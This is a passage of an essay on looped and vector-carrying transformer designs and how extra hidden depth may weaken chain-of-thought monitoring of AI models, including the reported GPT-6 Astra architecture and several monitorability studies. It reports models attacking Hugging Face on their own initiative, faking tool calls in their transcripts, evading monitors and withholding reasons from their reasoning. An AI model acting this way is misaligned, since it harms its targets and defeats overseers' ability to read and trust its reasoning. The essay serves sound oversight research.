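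These are commercial advantages as well as safety advantages, so developers have a business reason to keep models reasoning in text. They could still switch to vectors if the gain in capability were large enough.

### Why reinforcement learning weakens the barrier

In pretraining, latent reasoning gives up the ability to process existing text in parallel. Reinforcement learning has no such text to start with, so the model first has to write its attempts, which takes a transformer one pass per token. Carrying a vector from one pass to the next adds very little to that work: Huang and colleagues measured a 9 per cent increase in the time per token.

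The disadvantage returns when the training program updates the weights. By then the attempts are finished text, so an ordinary transformer can process each one in a single parallel pass. A model that carries vectors has to work through each attempt step by step again or use an approximation. Huang and colleagues saved the vectors from the writing phase and used them as the starting point for the update. On GSM8K, this raised the share of problems solved on the first attempt from 12 to 14 per cent, and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 41 to 50 per cent. The ordinary transformer reached 7 and 38 per cent.

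*Recurrent Looped Transformer* (Zhang, 2026) points out that saved vectors no longer match what the model would compute once training changes its weights, so an exact update has to replay the whole attempt. Treating the saved vectors as fixed also cuts off part of the error signal. Reinforcement learning therefore reduces the cost of latent reasoning but doesn't eliminate it.

A sequential design also has less efficiency to lose in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because reinforcement learning uses chips less fully to begin with. In its estimates of developers' training spending, the research group Epoch AI assumes that pretraining reaches 15–35 per cent of a chip's peak speed and reinforcement learning only 5–20 per cent, because so much of reinforcement learning consists of generating text.

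The slowdown from carrying a vector depends on how training time is split between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues found that it made a pretraining step take 2.96 times as long and generation 1.09 times as long. Training would therefore take about 2.9 times as long if pretraining accounted for 95 per cent of an ordinary transformer's training time, and about 1.5 times as long if it accounted for 20 per cent. These rough estimates are somewhat low because they treat all of reinforcement learning as generation and ignore the updates.

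Good figures for the actual mix are scarce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2025 that spending on reinforcement learning was "small for all players". About a year later, the newsletter Signal to Noise, which quotes him, reported that 80 per cent of the compute for training leading models went into post-training (everything after pretraining), but it does not explain where that figure comes from.

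Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. According to Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* (2026), Cursor's launch graphic attributes about 85 per cent of the model's total compute to Cursor's own further training and reinforcement learning. Digital Applied, a marketing firm's blog, reports that post-training an earlier version, Composer 1.5, used more compute than pretraining its base model.

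The 85 per cent includes both reinforcement learning and continued pretraining, which a transformer can still do in parallel. Cursor also specialises in improving a model that another company pretrained, so its mix may differ from that of a laboratory that builds its own. Kourabi and Patel (2026), of the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in January that the laboratories were concentrating on scaling up compute for reinforcement learning, but the opening of their analysis contains no figure for this. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) calls the data on such scaling thin. There is good evidence that laboratories are scaling up compute for reinforcement learning, but not that 80 or 85 per cent is typical of the industry.

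### Designs that carry a vector from token to token

Coconut replaces written reasoning with vectors, while several designs from 2026 keep the writing and add a hidden channel. The model still produces a token at every step, which preserves the random variety that reinforcement learning needs, but it also feeds a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer of the next forward pass.

The Latent Recurrent Transformer takes a vector from one pass and, in the next, adds it to the input of every layer and mixes it into the keys and values. The vector works best when it comes from layer 12 of 20, slightly above the middle of the network. During generation, the previous pass has already computed the vector, so the model needs no extra passes.

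Training exactly this way would mean going through the text one token at a time. Huang and colleagues approximate it in three rounds, however long the text is. The first round processes the whole text without any carried vectors and saves the vector at every position. The second recomputes the odd positions using the saved vectors from their neighbours, and the third recomputes the even positions using the updated vectors from the odd ones. In theory this takes twice the compute of ordinary training, but each step took 2.96 times as long, partly because the half-sized rounds used the GPUs less efficiently.

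The approximation preserves most of the benefit, at least in small models. Exact training was feasible on texts of 256 tokens, where it took 256 rounds. In models with 8 and 12 layers, three rounds of the approximation recovered about three-quarters of the exact method's advantage over an ordinary transformer.

A follow-up study, *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026), adds more hidden computation by inserting a "thought token" after each ordinary token. Each thought token is one more pass through the same layers, with a vector as input and no word as output. Huang and colleagues compared this with doubling the number of layers in an ordinary transformer. At equal training compute, the deeper model was ahead by 0.014 bits per byte in the smallest runs but by only 0.001 in the largest, although the model with thought tokens had about 46 per cent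 fewer parameters and saw half as much distinct text. When they stopped passing the vector on to the next ordinary token, the smaller model's score worsened from 0.783 to 0.792, so the hidden channel mattered here too.

A design that runs the same weights twice for each token suits hardware on which memory space is scarce. It stores about half as many weights as the model with twice as many layers, but it saves little memory traffic because it still has to run them twice. Generation took 2.3 times as long as with the original transformer, and slightly longer than with the double-depth model.

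Zhang proposes to accept the sequential computation instead of approximating it. The Recurrent Looped Transformer has 48 layers that process known text in parallel and another 48 that carry a vector through every token in order, even during pretraining. After 1,000 tokens, a hidden chain of computation could run through 48,000 layers without passing through a written token. Zhang writes that gains in reasoning, hardware efficiency and the scaling of reinforcement learning "remain to be established".

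A trained model may not use a long path through the network for long reasoning. The approximate methods give it little practice, since error signals pass back through only a few rounds. Thought tokens also stopped helping beyond the number used in training. A model trained with up to two scored 0.776 with two and 0.787 with four, where lower is better. But if larger models did learn to use the hidden channel, a reader might not notice at first, because the models would still write text at every step, even though less of their reasoning had to appear in it.

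### Adding the channel after pretraining

The most informative results on how much compute this takes come from *T²MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a Princeton design that carries a vector between two middle layers. Linking only 6 of the 30 layers gave better average results on standard language tests than linking all of them. The design adds at most about 8 per cent to the time per generated token, but training takes two to four times as long because it refines the carried vectors up to 16 times. The carried vector improved the model, but an ordinary transformer with 135 million parameters scored higher on those tests when it was trained for the same number of GPU hours, which supports the guess in *AI 2027*.

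The advantage was much larger on a task that needs hidden sequential steps. Cai and colleagues combined the five-object tracking test with a lookup. After every move, small models had to give the new arrangement and find its code word in a made-up dictionary. The new design was almost perfect on lists as long as those it was trained on. An ordinary transformer and an LSTM failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps. The task suits a design that combines the strengths of transformers and LSTMs, so it may exaggerate the benefit for everyday work.

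Cai and colleagues also added the channel to a pretrained transformer with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics. It solved 39.9 per cent of GSM8K problems, compared with 35.8 per cent for the same model trained on the same extra data without the channel. On MATH500, a harder set, the scores were 18.0 and 12.8 per cent. The team has yet to repeat the experiments with different random seeds or try much larger models. If the result holds at scale, a developer could pretrain an ordinary transformer in parallel and train sequentially only in the final stages, where generating text is already much of the work.

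## Looped transformers: more hidden computation on current chips

A looped transformer applies the same layers several times before it produces a token, which gives the model more hidden steps. Training can still process all the tokens in a text in parallel, so developers can build looped models on the GPUs they already own. Carrying a vector from one token to the next also adds hidden steps, but those steps have to run in order, which slows training. If looped transformers became common, models might need to write out less of their reasoning, even if the hardware stayed the same.

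### Running the same layers again

The idea goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018. The vectors that leave the last layer of the loop go back into its first layer, and the same weights process them again. Some designs also keep a few ordinary layers before and after the loop. The number of layers that each token passes through is the model's effective depth:

L_eff = L_fixed + T × L_loop

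Here L_fixed is the number of layers that run once, L_loop is the number inside the loop, and T is the number of loops.

Ouro-2.6B, a research model from 2025 with 2.6 billion parameters, runs all 48 of its layers four times, which gives an effective depth of 4 × 48 = 192. Huginn, also from 2025, has 3.5 billion parameters but only eight layers. Four of them form the loop, and the other four run once. Its developers varied the number of loops during training, averaging 32, which gives an effective depth of 4 + 32 × 4 = 132. After training, they ran it with up to 64 loops, an effective depth of 260.

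Looping keeps training parallel because each vector stays at its own position in the text. Suppose Ouro trains on 1,000 tokens. As in any transformer, each layer can process them all together. After layer 48, the chip has an output for every position, so it can start the second loop for all 1,000 tokens at once. The four loops take 192 sequential layer computations, each of which processes 1,000 vectors in parallel. The latent chain of thought in the earlier example, with 1,000 vectors in a 60-layer model, took 60,060 sequential layer computations.

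Ouro's hidden chain of steps is also limited to 192 layers between one token and the next, however long the text becomes. In the standard design, each loop attends only to the keys and values that the same loop stored for earlier tokens, so a result from the fourth loop can return to the first only through a written token. As MBaert pointed out, the limit no longer holds if the loops share their stored keys and values.

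### What shared weights save

At two bytes per weight, Ouro-2.6B occupies 5.2 gigabytes of memory. An ordinary model with 192 layers of the same width would occupy about 20.8 gigabytes. Looping therefore cuts the memory needed for weights to a quarter. It does not reduce the amount of arithmetic, because every token still goes through 192 layers.

Looping reduces memory traffic only if the weights stay on the chip between uses, and on an H100 they would not. Each of Ouro's layers has about 100 megabytes of weights, twice the size of the cache. By the time the second loop starts, the chip has overwritten layer 1 and has to fetch it again. To produce one token for a single user, the chip reads all 5.2 gigabytes of weights four times, which takes about 6.2 milliseconds. The ordinary 192-layer model would take just as long, while a single pass through Ouro's layers would take 1.6 milliseconds.

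Looping also doesn't shrink the memory that stores the text's keys and values. If each loop keeps its own set, four loops need four times as much as one.

Zeitoun and colleagues at MIT compared ordinary transformers with looped ones of the same effective depth, and their measurements fit this account. Their largest looped model had four layers before the loop, ten layers that ran three times, and four layers after it, for an effective depth of 38. It had 0.99 billion parameters, compared with 2.02 billion in the ordinary model, but the two trained at almost the same speed on the same eight H100s. The looped model's perplexity was slightly worse, at 8.68 against 8.60. A version with a few extra connections between loops, called Hyperloop, reached 8.49.

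A looped model saves memory, but repeating layers adds arithmetic. Press coverage has sometimes confused saving memory with saving computation. Kahn, for example, describes looping as a way to use less computing power for each prompt.

Looping can also save time on a chip that holds the repeated weights. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Allocating Recurrent Compute in Looped Language Models*, using a small FPGA, a chip with circuits that engineers can rewire. They looped only the mixer, the part of each layer that combines information from different tokens, and ran the larger feed-forward part once. The chip kept the mixer's weights in its own memory and repeated the mixer when it would otherwise have been waiting for the feed-forward weights to arrive from main memory. It produced 152.3 tokens per second with four loops and 152.2 with one.

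The model in that test had 13 million parameters, and the benefit shrank as memory bandwidth rose. Large models are harder to keep in fast memory. If a model's vectors hold 8,192 numbers, a standard attention layer has four tables of the size in the earlier example. Together they take up 537 megabytes, more than ten times an H100's cache, so an operator would have to divide the layer among many chips.

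Saving space matters most on phones. In data centres, Zeitoun and colleagues consider it secondary to computation and data movement, so a company that runs its models there would have little reason to loop them. But they add that a model that fits on fewer chips spends less time on communication between chips, and that future models may be so large that memory for their weights becomes a main constraint even in data centres. *How to Loop MoE* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly for looping because, as arithmetic outpaces memory on new chips, it increasingly makes sense to compute more and store less.

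### Why Loopie stops at two loops

To justify the loops, a looped model has to outperform the larger ordinary model that could be trained on the same budget, as well as an ordinary model with the same number of weights. *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a paper from IQuest Research, puts the size of that larger model at about 10.4 billion parameters for Ouro-2.6B and 112 billion for Huginn. The Huginn figure is too high because only half of the model's layers repeat. Running 132 layers instead of eight multiplies the computation by about 16, not 32, so the larger model should have closer to 60 billion parameters. Earlier research had generally found that using the computation for more parameters worked better than using it for loops.

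The IQuest team tried to reverse that result with Loopie, a pair of looped mixture-of-experts (MoE) models that appeared in July 2026. The larger has 20 billion parameters, about 2 billion of them active for each token. The team designed it in three steps, starting from an ordinary MoE model with 30 billion parameters, 48 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers.

First they halved the number of layers to 24 and ran each one twice. The amount of arithmetic stayed the same, but training needed about half as much memory for activations, because Loopie's training program stores only the input to each layer's first run and recomputes the rest for the backward pass.

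Next they used the free memory to give each GPU two texts at a time instead of one, which made the GPUs more efficient. Finally they made the model bigger, with 27 layers and vectors of 2,304 numbers, so that a training step again took as long as the ordinary model's.

The resulting Loopie-20B trailed the ordinary model at first, overtook it after about 600 billion tokens, and was still ahead when the comparison ended at 800 billion. The looped model also did better in four smaller pairs of models matched in the same way.

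Gao and colleagues matched the models by time on the same GPUs, though they call the comparison compute-matched. They estimate that the main layers of Loopie-20B do 42 per cent more arithmetic per token than those of the ordinary model. They attribute the whole gain in efficiency to the larger batch, which the ordinary model could not use because it ran short of memory. A GPU with enough memory for both models to use the larger batch would presumably remove that part of Loopie's advantage. Looping may therefore have succeeded here because it suited the hardware, much as the transformer did. The result also qualifies the view that memory matters little in data centres, although the scarce memory held activations during training rather than weights.

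Loopie repeats its layers in a different order from Ouro and Huginn. With three layers and two loops, the other models would run them in the order 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, while Loopie would run them in the order 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3. Loopie therefore uses each layer's weights twice in a row, but an H100's cache is too small to hold a whole layer and avoid fetching it again. Even the weights that Loopie-20B uses for one token come to roughly 100 megabytes per layer. Gao and colleagues mention the shorter interval between uses, but they credit none of the measured speedup to it.

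Their stated reasons concern training across many GPUs. Developers often split a large model across groups of chips, with the first few layers on one group, the next few on another, and so on. If the whole stack repeats, the last group has to send its output back to the first, which leaves chips idle. If each layer repeats on its own, both runs happen on the same group.

Repeating layers one at a time also gave better results with longer training. In the smaller Loopie model, repeating the whole stack was slightly ahead until about 1.2 trillion tokens and then fell behind. Gao and colleagues suggest that a layer can do its job more consistently if its two runs are consecutive. In a 48-layer model that repeats as a whole, layer 3 would have to work at both step 3 and step 51. They acknowledge that earlier studies of transformer layers make this explanation plausible but don't prove it.

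They stopped at two loops because later loops helped much less. In a model with 0.25 billion active parameters, they compared running the layers several times with storing several times as many layers, and the first repetition gave the largest benefit for the computation it added. They expect higher loop counts to be useful mainly where computation is cheap after training or where the model can vary the number of loops.

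Loopie-20B's effective depth may be the most important number for oversight. The model runs 27 layers twice, for an effective depth of 54, only six more than the ordinary model it beat. A developer can loop layers to save memory, as the IQuest team did, without giving the model much more room for hidden reasoning.

### Tests with more loops

Nanbeige4.2-3B, a Chinese model with public weights from the summer of 2026, also uses two loops, running its 22 layers twice for an effective depth of 44. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, its developers found that two loops offered the best trade-off and that more brought almost no benefit. Even with two loops, the model had only about 75 per cent of the token efficiency of a standard architecture, meaning it learned less from each token than it would have with separate layers.

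More loops can help if the design changes. *Looping Beyond Twice* (He, Li and colleagues, October 2026) identified two reasons why looped MoE models had stopped improving after two loops. Each layer adds its result to the vector it receives, so the numbers grow with every loop until training becomes unstable. The router also tends to pick the same experts in every loop, so later loops repeat earlier work.

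The LOOM design makes each layer's addition smaller as the number of loops rises and mixes in the token's original vector at the start of every loop after the first. Each loop has its own router but uses the same experts, and a running average of earlier attention results carries forward. During training, LOOM passes error signals back through at most three loops. At 12 loops, this cut the training time of a model with about 350 million parameters from 26.1 hours to 12.6.

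Among versions using nearly equal computation, a 700-million-parameter LOOM model did best with five loops. Its perplexity fell from 18.36 without loops to 16.54, but its average score on other tests rose only from 38.8 to 39.5 per cent. When He and colleagues let computation grow with the number of loops, a model with 1.7 billion parameters improved up to nine loops, at an effective depth of 135. They trained it on at most 60 billion tokens, far fewer than the trillions used to train Loopie and Nanbeige, so it is unclear whether five loops would still be best in a commercial model.

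A model with more loops is not necessarily deeper. Wang and colleagues began with eight MoE layers of eight experts each, run twice, then rearranged the same experts into a single layer of 64, run 16 times. The loops gave both versions 16 layers of depth, and so the same room for hidden sequential steps. Each token also used the same amount of expert computation. When each pass had its own attention weights, the 16-loop version predicted text slightly better after training on 100 billion tokens.

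| Model | Stored layers | Loops | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest Hyperloop | 18 | 3 | 38 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 22 | 2 | 44 |
| Loopie-20B | 27 | 2 | 54 |
| Huginn | 8 | 32 on average in training, up to 64 afterwards | 132, up to 260 |
| Largest LOOM | 15 | 9 | 135 |
| Ouro-2.6B | 48 | 4 | 192 |

Ouro is deeper with four loops than Huginn is with 32.

### The Astra reports

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming GPT-6 Astra model with recurrent depth, another name for looping. Hashim writes that the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* (2026), an essay published the next day, the report compared the technique to Huginn's and said that OpenAI was limiting its use to keep the chain of thought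 legible.

The report alarmed safety researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, wrote that if it was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far. He had just led an investigation of a July incident in which OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative, and the models' chains of thought had been essential evidence. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote on X that OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines.

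Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours that the reporting was "confused". He said the computational depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that did not depend on changes in architecture.

If Astra is at most twice as deep as GPT-4, it must still write out any calculation that needs a much longer chain of steps. But OpenAI has never published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders cannot convert the ratio into a number of layers. The statement also doesn't specify the number of loops, since a shallow stack run four times can have the same depth as a deeper one run once. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* guesses three or four loops.

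#### Whether the number of loops is a dial

Greenblatt welcomed the disclosure but pointed out that it was consistent with Astra having a "dial" that OpenAI had set low and could easily turn up. Greenblatt asked whether a little extra training would let the model make good use of many more loops, whether Astra's hidden reasoning had already improved faster than the trend, and whether the new architecture would make much greater depth attractive in later models.

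Several experts told Kahn that they worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because rival companies might copy the technique and extend it until nobody could follow their models' reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Pachocki in a reply that he had the same worry even if OpenAI itself goes no further.

Critics of the alarm answered that the difficulty of monitoring a model depends on its effective depth, not on whether it loops. The commenter thebes argued that a 32-layer model looped twice is no harder to monitor than a 64-layer model that runs once, and suspects it is slightly easier because shared weights restrict what the model can compute. Raschka calls looping a "tiny architectural tweak" and concedes that more passes might let a model write fewer reasoning tokens, but says that making an ordinary model larger would too.

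The published models support this reply. Loopie-20B is hardly deeper than its ordinary rival, and the two versions that Wang and colleagues compared have equal depth despite very different loop counts. But the reply assumes that depth is fixed. In a follow-up comment, the essay's writer agrees that a looped model is no more worrying than an ordinary one of equal maximum depth, but worries about how cheaply a developer could increase that maximum. Deepening an ordinary transformer makes pretraining slower and more expensive, and nobody can add layers once the model is in use. But a developer could train a looped transformer mostly with few loops and then run it with many.

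Huginn shows that this can work. It rarely trained with as many as 64 loops but could use that many afterwards, probably helped by the variation in its training. Other looped models are less flexible. The essay's survey of the research, compiled by Anthropic's Claude Fable, cites a study in which performance became unpredictable beyond the number of loops used in training. In that study, ordinary looped transformers with 318 million parameters deteriorated between three and six loops and collapsed at nine. The essay's writer had not read most of the papers in the survey. If Astra always trained with the same small number of loops, running it with more might require substantial retraining, but OpenAI has not said how it trained the model.

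Developers' incentive to increase the number of loops is also uncertain. The largest looped models with published designs use fewer loops than Huginn did, because developers get more from spending the computation elsewhere. LOOM's five loops are the best evidence against a ceiling of two. But none of these experiments comes near Astra's scale, and a company that has already paid for pretraining might accept an inefficient number of loops on a few very valuable tasks.

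#### How much depth would be too much

The AI safety researcher Fabien Roger proposes counting an AI as relying mainly on text if no hidden chain of computation exceeds 100,000 sequential operations. Roger estimates that a forward pass of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, takes about 400 sequential operations, so it could loop 250 times without exceeding this limit.

That allowance depends heavily on what counts as an operation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who count individual additions and multiplications, put the upper bound for Gemma 3 27B at 11,662 steps. By their count, nine loops of that model could exceed 100,000 steps. A limit on hidden depth is therefore hard to interpret or enforce without a standard way of counting them.

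Geoffrey Irving, another safety researcher, objects to any generous limit. Irving has been asking specialists in circuit complexity how much safety a limit on depth provides, and so far they have said that it has to be very low to provide much. Irving calls a limit a "fake bound" if it allows hidden depth in the hundreds, even if the model regularly writes a readable token.

The essay cites the Hugging Face incident as a further reason for caution. The models involved sometimes faked tool calls, writing invented records of commands and results into their own transcripts. A model that can do this convincingly needs only enough hidden reasoning to produce the first fake. It can then hide further reasoning behind that fake, so it doesn't have to work out a whole plan in one forward pass. According to the essay, twice GPT-4's depth is probably not enough to do this reliably, but 10 or 20 times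 might be.

#### What OpenAI has confirmed

Pachocki's ratio is the only figure OpenAI gave for Astra's depth in its response. Pachocki did not deny that Astra uses loops, and when Hashim asked for details, the company referred back to his statement. Kahn, however, reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping, which would amount to a confirmation. But Pachocki's statement does not mention loops, and the claim about limits also appears in the original report. Kahn adds that Pachocki promised more information about the architecture later.

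OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, does not settle the matter, because its section on data and training describes reinforcement learning and data filtering but not the architecture. OpenAI's tests found Astra harder to monitor than earlier models. The card also reports that Astra has more control over what its chain of thought contains, and says OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes are not the cause. Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at the company, blamed the loss of monitorability on rising capability, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI ‘Thinks.’* Outsiders cannot check either statement without knowing what changed. Greater hidden depth could be one source of the extra capability, in which case the two explanations would overlap.

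OpenAI has thus confirmed a limit on depth relative to GPT-4. The only evidence for loops is one anonymous source and the absence of a denial. OpenAI has not said how many loops Astra may have, whether that number can be adjusted, or whether the loops share stored keys and values.

### Looping without the delay

Research on looped models continued after the dispute, with LOOM in October and a design from ByteDance's Seed laboratory in November. When a looped model generates text, each token has to wait for all the loops to run one after another. The ByteDance design, described in *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), removes most of that delay by changing what one loop passes to the next.

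In Ouro and Loopie, each loop continues from the vector that the previous loop produced for the same token. In ByteDance's faster versions, each loop starts from the token's original vector and receives the previous loop's results only through attention, as keys and values made from that loop's final outputs at earlier tokens. Training can still process the whole text in parallel, one loop at a time. During generation, the results for earlier tokens are already in memory, so a new token needs to go through the layers only once.

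A small looped model with about 113 million parameters took 997 milliseconds to read a 4,096-token prompt and generate 64 more tokens, about the same as an ordinary transformer, which took 1,001 milliseconds. A related model with 700 million parameters matched an ordinary one after training on 1.7 times fewer tokens, but this comparison leaves out the extra computation that the loops require in training.

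The faster method also removes the limit on hidden depth that Ouro and Loopie keep. The first layer can read keys and values from the end of the stack at earlier tokens, so the hidden chain grows with every token, as it does in Zhang's Recurrent Looped Transformer. Zhu and colleagues present the ability to continue beyond the number of loops used in training as an advantage, but they did not test whether their models use it for long hidden reasoning. A developer who adopted the method only to make a looped model respond faster would still lose the fixed limit on its hidden reasoning. The change would not show up in the loop count, because each new token goes through the layers only once.

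## What the measurements say about architecture and monitorability

In 2026, OpenAI and the AI Security Institute both found that newer models were harder to monitor. This could be because their architectures do more computation before each token. More capable models may also need to write less whatever their architecture, and training can change what any model writes. A new model usually differs from its predecessor in architecture, capability and training, so the decline in monitorability alone does not show what caused it.

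### Monitorability and two proxies for it

Researchers can measure monitorability directly by influencing a model in a known way, such as by putting a hint in its prompt, and counting how often a monitor that reads the chain of thought detects the influence. They also track two properties that this monitoring depends on. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) explains that transformers have to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and that models struggle to suppress information even when told to.

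As a model's no-CoT capability rises, it can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning, so it has less need to write. Models also have trouble suppressing information in their written reasoning, which shows up as low CoT controllability, the ability to change what that reasoning contains when told to. OpenAI used both measures in its November 2026 study of the influences on monitorability and called them imperfect proxies. A model that can solve a problem silently may still write out the solution, and a model that can follow instructions about its reasoning may never use that ability to hide anything.

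### How much changed in 2026

The AI Security Institute measures no-CoT capability with mathematics problems, rating their difficulty by the time a strong competition student would need. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's December results, gives an estimate of about 40 minutes for GPT-6 Astra. The estimate for the best model the institute had tested before was about 6 minutes.

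That increase is well above the earlier trend. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a Redwood Research study by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, measured how long people typically take on questions that a model answers correctly half the time without a chain of thought. That time had doubled roughly every year since 2019, and the study estimated it at about three minutes for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model. At that rate, going from 6 minutes to 40 would take about two years and nine months. The comparison is loose because the two groups used different questions. The institute also cautioned in the Astra system card that its estimate might be too high if some of the problems had been in Astra's training data.

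Controllability rose even more sharply. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced more than 13,000 tasks that each pair an ordinary test question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case. Of the 13 reasoning models OpenAI tested, the most controllable followed the instruction 15.4 per cent of the time and the least controllable 0.1 per cent. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were failing to comply, but kept failing. Six months later, the Astra system card reported a success rate of 60.9 per cent for chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. For chains of that length, the rate was 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7 per cent for GPT-5.5 Thinking.

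The AI Security Institute also found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. According to 凤凰网科技, they still struggled to do this when the reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, and the institute had no figures on how often models omit content without an explicit instruction. In simulated tests, recent models evaded monitors more often than earlier ones. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write in the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening faster than they had anticipated.

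OpenAI's direct tests of Astra agree with the proxies. The system card reports less incriminating information in the chain of thought when the model misbehaves. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that Astra's chains are shorter, often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs, and are more often empty or nearly empty.

### Running one model with more loops

The cleanest way to test for an effect of architecture is to change only the depth of a trained model. Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026) did this at the University of Illinois in October, in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*. Astra prompted the work, and they cite two tests in which it worked without a chain of thought. It did well on questions that require several linked steps in one test and solved complex reasoning problems in the other. They suggest these results could arise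 because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and needs fewer tokens to recover from them, or because looping lets a model do more computation before each token.

They used the 1.4-billion- and 2.6-billion-parameter versions of Ouro that ByteDance had trained to reason in text. To their knowledge, this was the only public model family that reasons well and lets the user change the number of loops after training. They ran each model with four loops (the default), six, and eight. Going from four loops to eight increases the larger model's effective depth from 192 layers to 384.

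The questions came from eight tasks in MonitorBench, an existing set of monitorability tests. In five of the tasks (logic, health, safety, engineering and science), the prompt contains the correct answer, presented as the user's guess. In the other three (knowledge, preference and legal judgment), it contains a condition the model should take into account. A second language model read the chain of thought and judged whether it mentioned this clue and used it to reach the answer. On the logic task, Wang and colleagues repeated the judging with two OpenAI models, and all three judges agreed more than 90 per cent of the time.

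The score allows for questions that the model could have answered without help. Suppose a model gets a question right in one attempt out of four without the clue and in all four with it. The clue accounts for three of the four correct answers, so the monitor should flag at least 75 per cent of them. A monitor that flags two, or 50 per cent, scores 50/75, or 67 per cent. One that flags three or four scores 100 per cent. The average score includes only questions on which the clue helped.

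Wang and colleagues asked the questions in an ordinary form and in two harder forms that told the model to withhold its reasons. On three tasks, the harder forms showed a clear difference between four loops and eight. The table gives the smaller Ouro model's results with one of those instructions.

| Task | Monitorability, 4 loops (%) | Monitorability, 8 loops (%) | Correct answers, 4 loops (%) | Correct answers, 8 loops (%) |
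|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 77.9 | 41.8 | 54.0 | 49.0 |
| Science | 40.8 | 23.6 | 52.4 | 59.3 |
| Engineering | 54.4 | 43.6 | 64.2 | 56.7 |

The other harder instruction produced similar declines on these tasks. On the remaining five, a monitor that read the chain of thought had fairly stable scores. The one exception was that, on the three tasks with a condition in the prompt, a monitor that saw only what the model did outside its chain of thought became much less effective as the number of loops increased.

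The extra loops might simply have damaged the model, which normally uses four. Wang and colleagues argue against this because accuracy held up. Averaged over the eight tasks, the smaller model answered 66.7 per cent of questions correctly with four loops and 67.2 per cent with eight. Across all 32 combinations of task, model and harder instruction, changes in accuracy did not correlate significantly with changes in monitorability. But the smaller model got worse at logic and engineering, two of the three tasks on which its monitorability fell, and a correlation over 32 combinations could miss an effect confined to a few tasks. The third task, science, is better evidence for their view, because the model became more accurate on it while becoming less monitorable.

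The size of the drop on logic is also uncertain because that task has only 50 questions, and the analysis includes only those where the clue helped at all three loop counts.

Shorter reasoning does not explain the declines either. The smaller model wrote an average of 3,745 tokens per question with four loops and 4,177 with eight, and on logic it also wrote slightly more with the extra loops. If depth replaced text, as one theory holds, the model should have needed fewer written steps. Instead it wrote about as much and mentioned the clue less. In one logic puzzle, about assigning five book chapters to five students, the chain of thought with four loops referred to the user's guess 22 times and treated it as the target. With six loops, it referred to the guess six times, as a check on its own working. With eight, it did not mention the guess.

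That pattern looks more like a rise in controllability than in no-CoT capability. The declines appeared when the prompt told the model to withhold something, and the deeper version complied better. Wang and colleagues did not measure either quantity, so this is an interpretation of their results. If it is right, extra depth can weaken monitoring even on tasks where the model still writes at length.

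### Looped models beside ordinary ones

Wang and colleagues also compared Nanbeige4.2-3B, whose loops cannot be changed after training, with six ordinary models. They chose two with a similar number of parameters, two with about as many layers as Nanbeige stores (22), and two with about as many as it runs (44). These are the average scores over the eight tasks when the prompt told the models to withhold their reasons.

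| Model | What it has in common with Nanbeige | Average monitorability (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nanbeige4.2-3B (looped) | | 78.8 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Parameters | 76.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Parameters | 66.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Stored layers | 69.5 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | Stored layers | 69.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Effective depth | 79.3 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Effective depth | 75.4 |

Nanbeige, the looped model, came second of seven. With ordinary prompts it came first, averaging 81.4 per cent against 67.2 to 76.9 per cent for the others. It was also the most monitorable of the group on logic, where Ouro's score fell the most. So looping does not in itself make a model's reasoning less informative. But Nanbeige loops only twice, and two of the other models have about the same depth without looping, so the comparison cannot show what happens to a model with several times the usual depth.

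In the table, the two ordinary models with about 22 layers also average 69 per cent, and the two with about 44 layers average 77 per cent. This is the opposite of the effect that the argument about depth predicts. However, the comparison is crude and does not show that more layers make a model easier to monitor, because the models also differ in size, training data, type of attention and general ability, all of which could affect the score.

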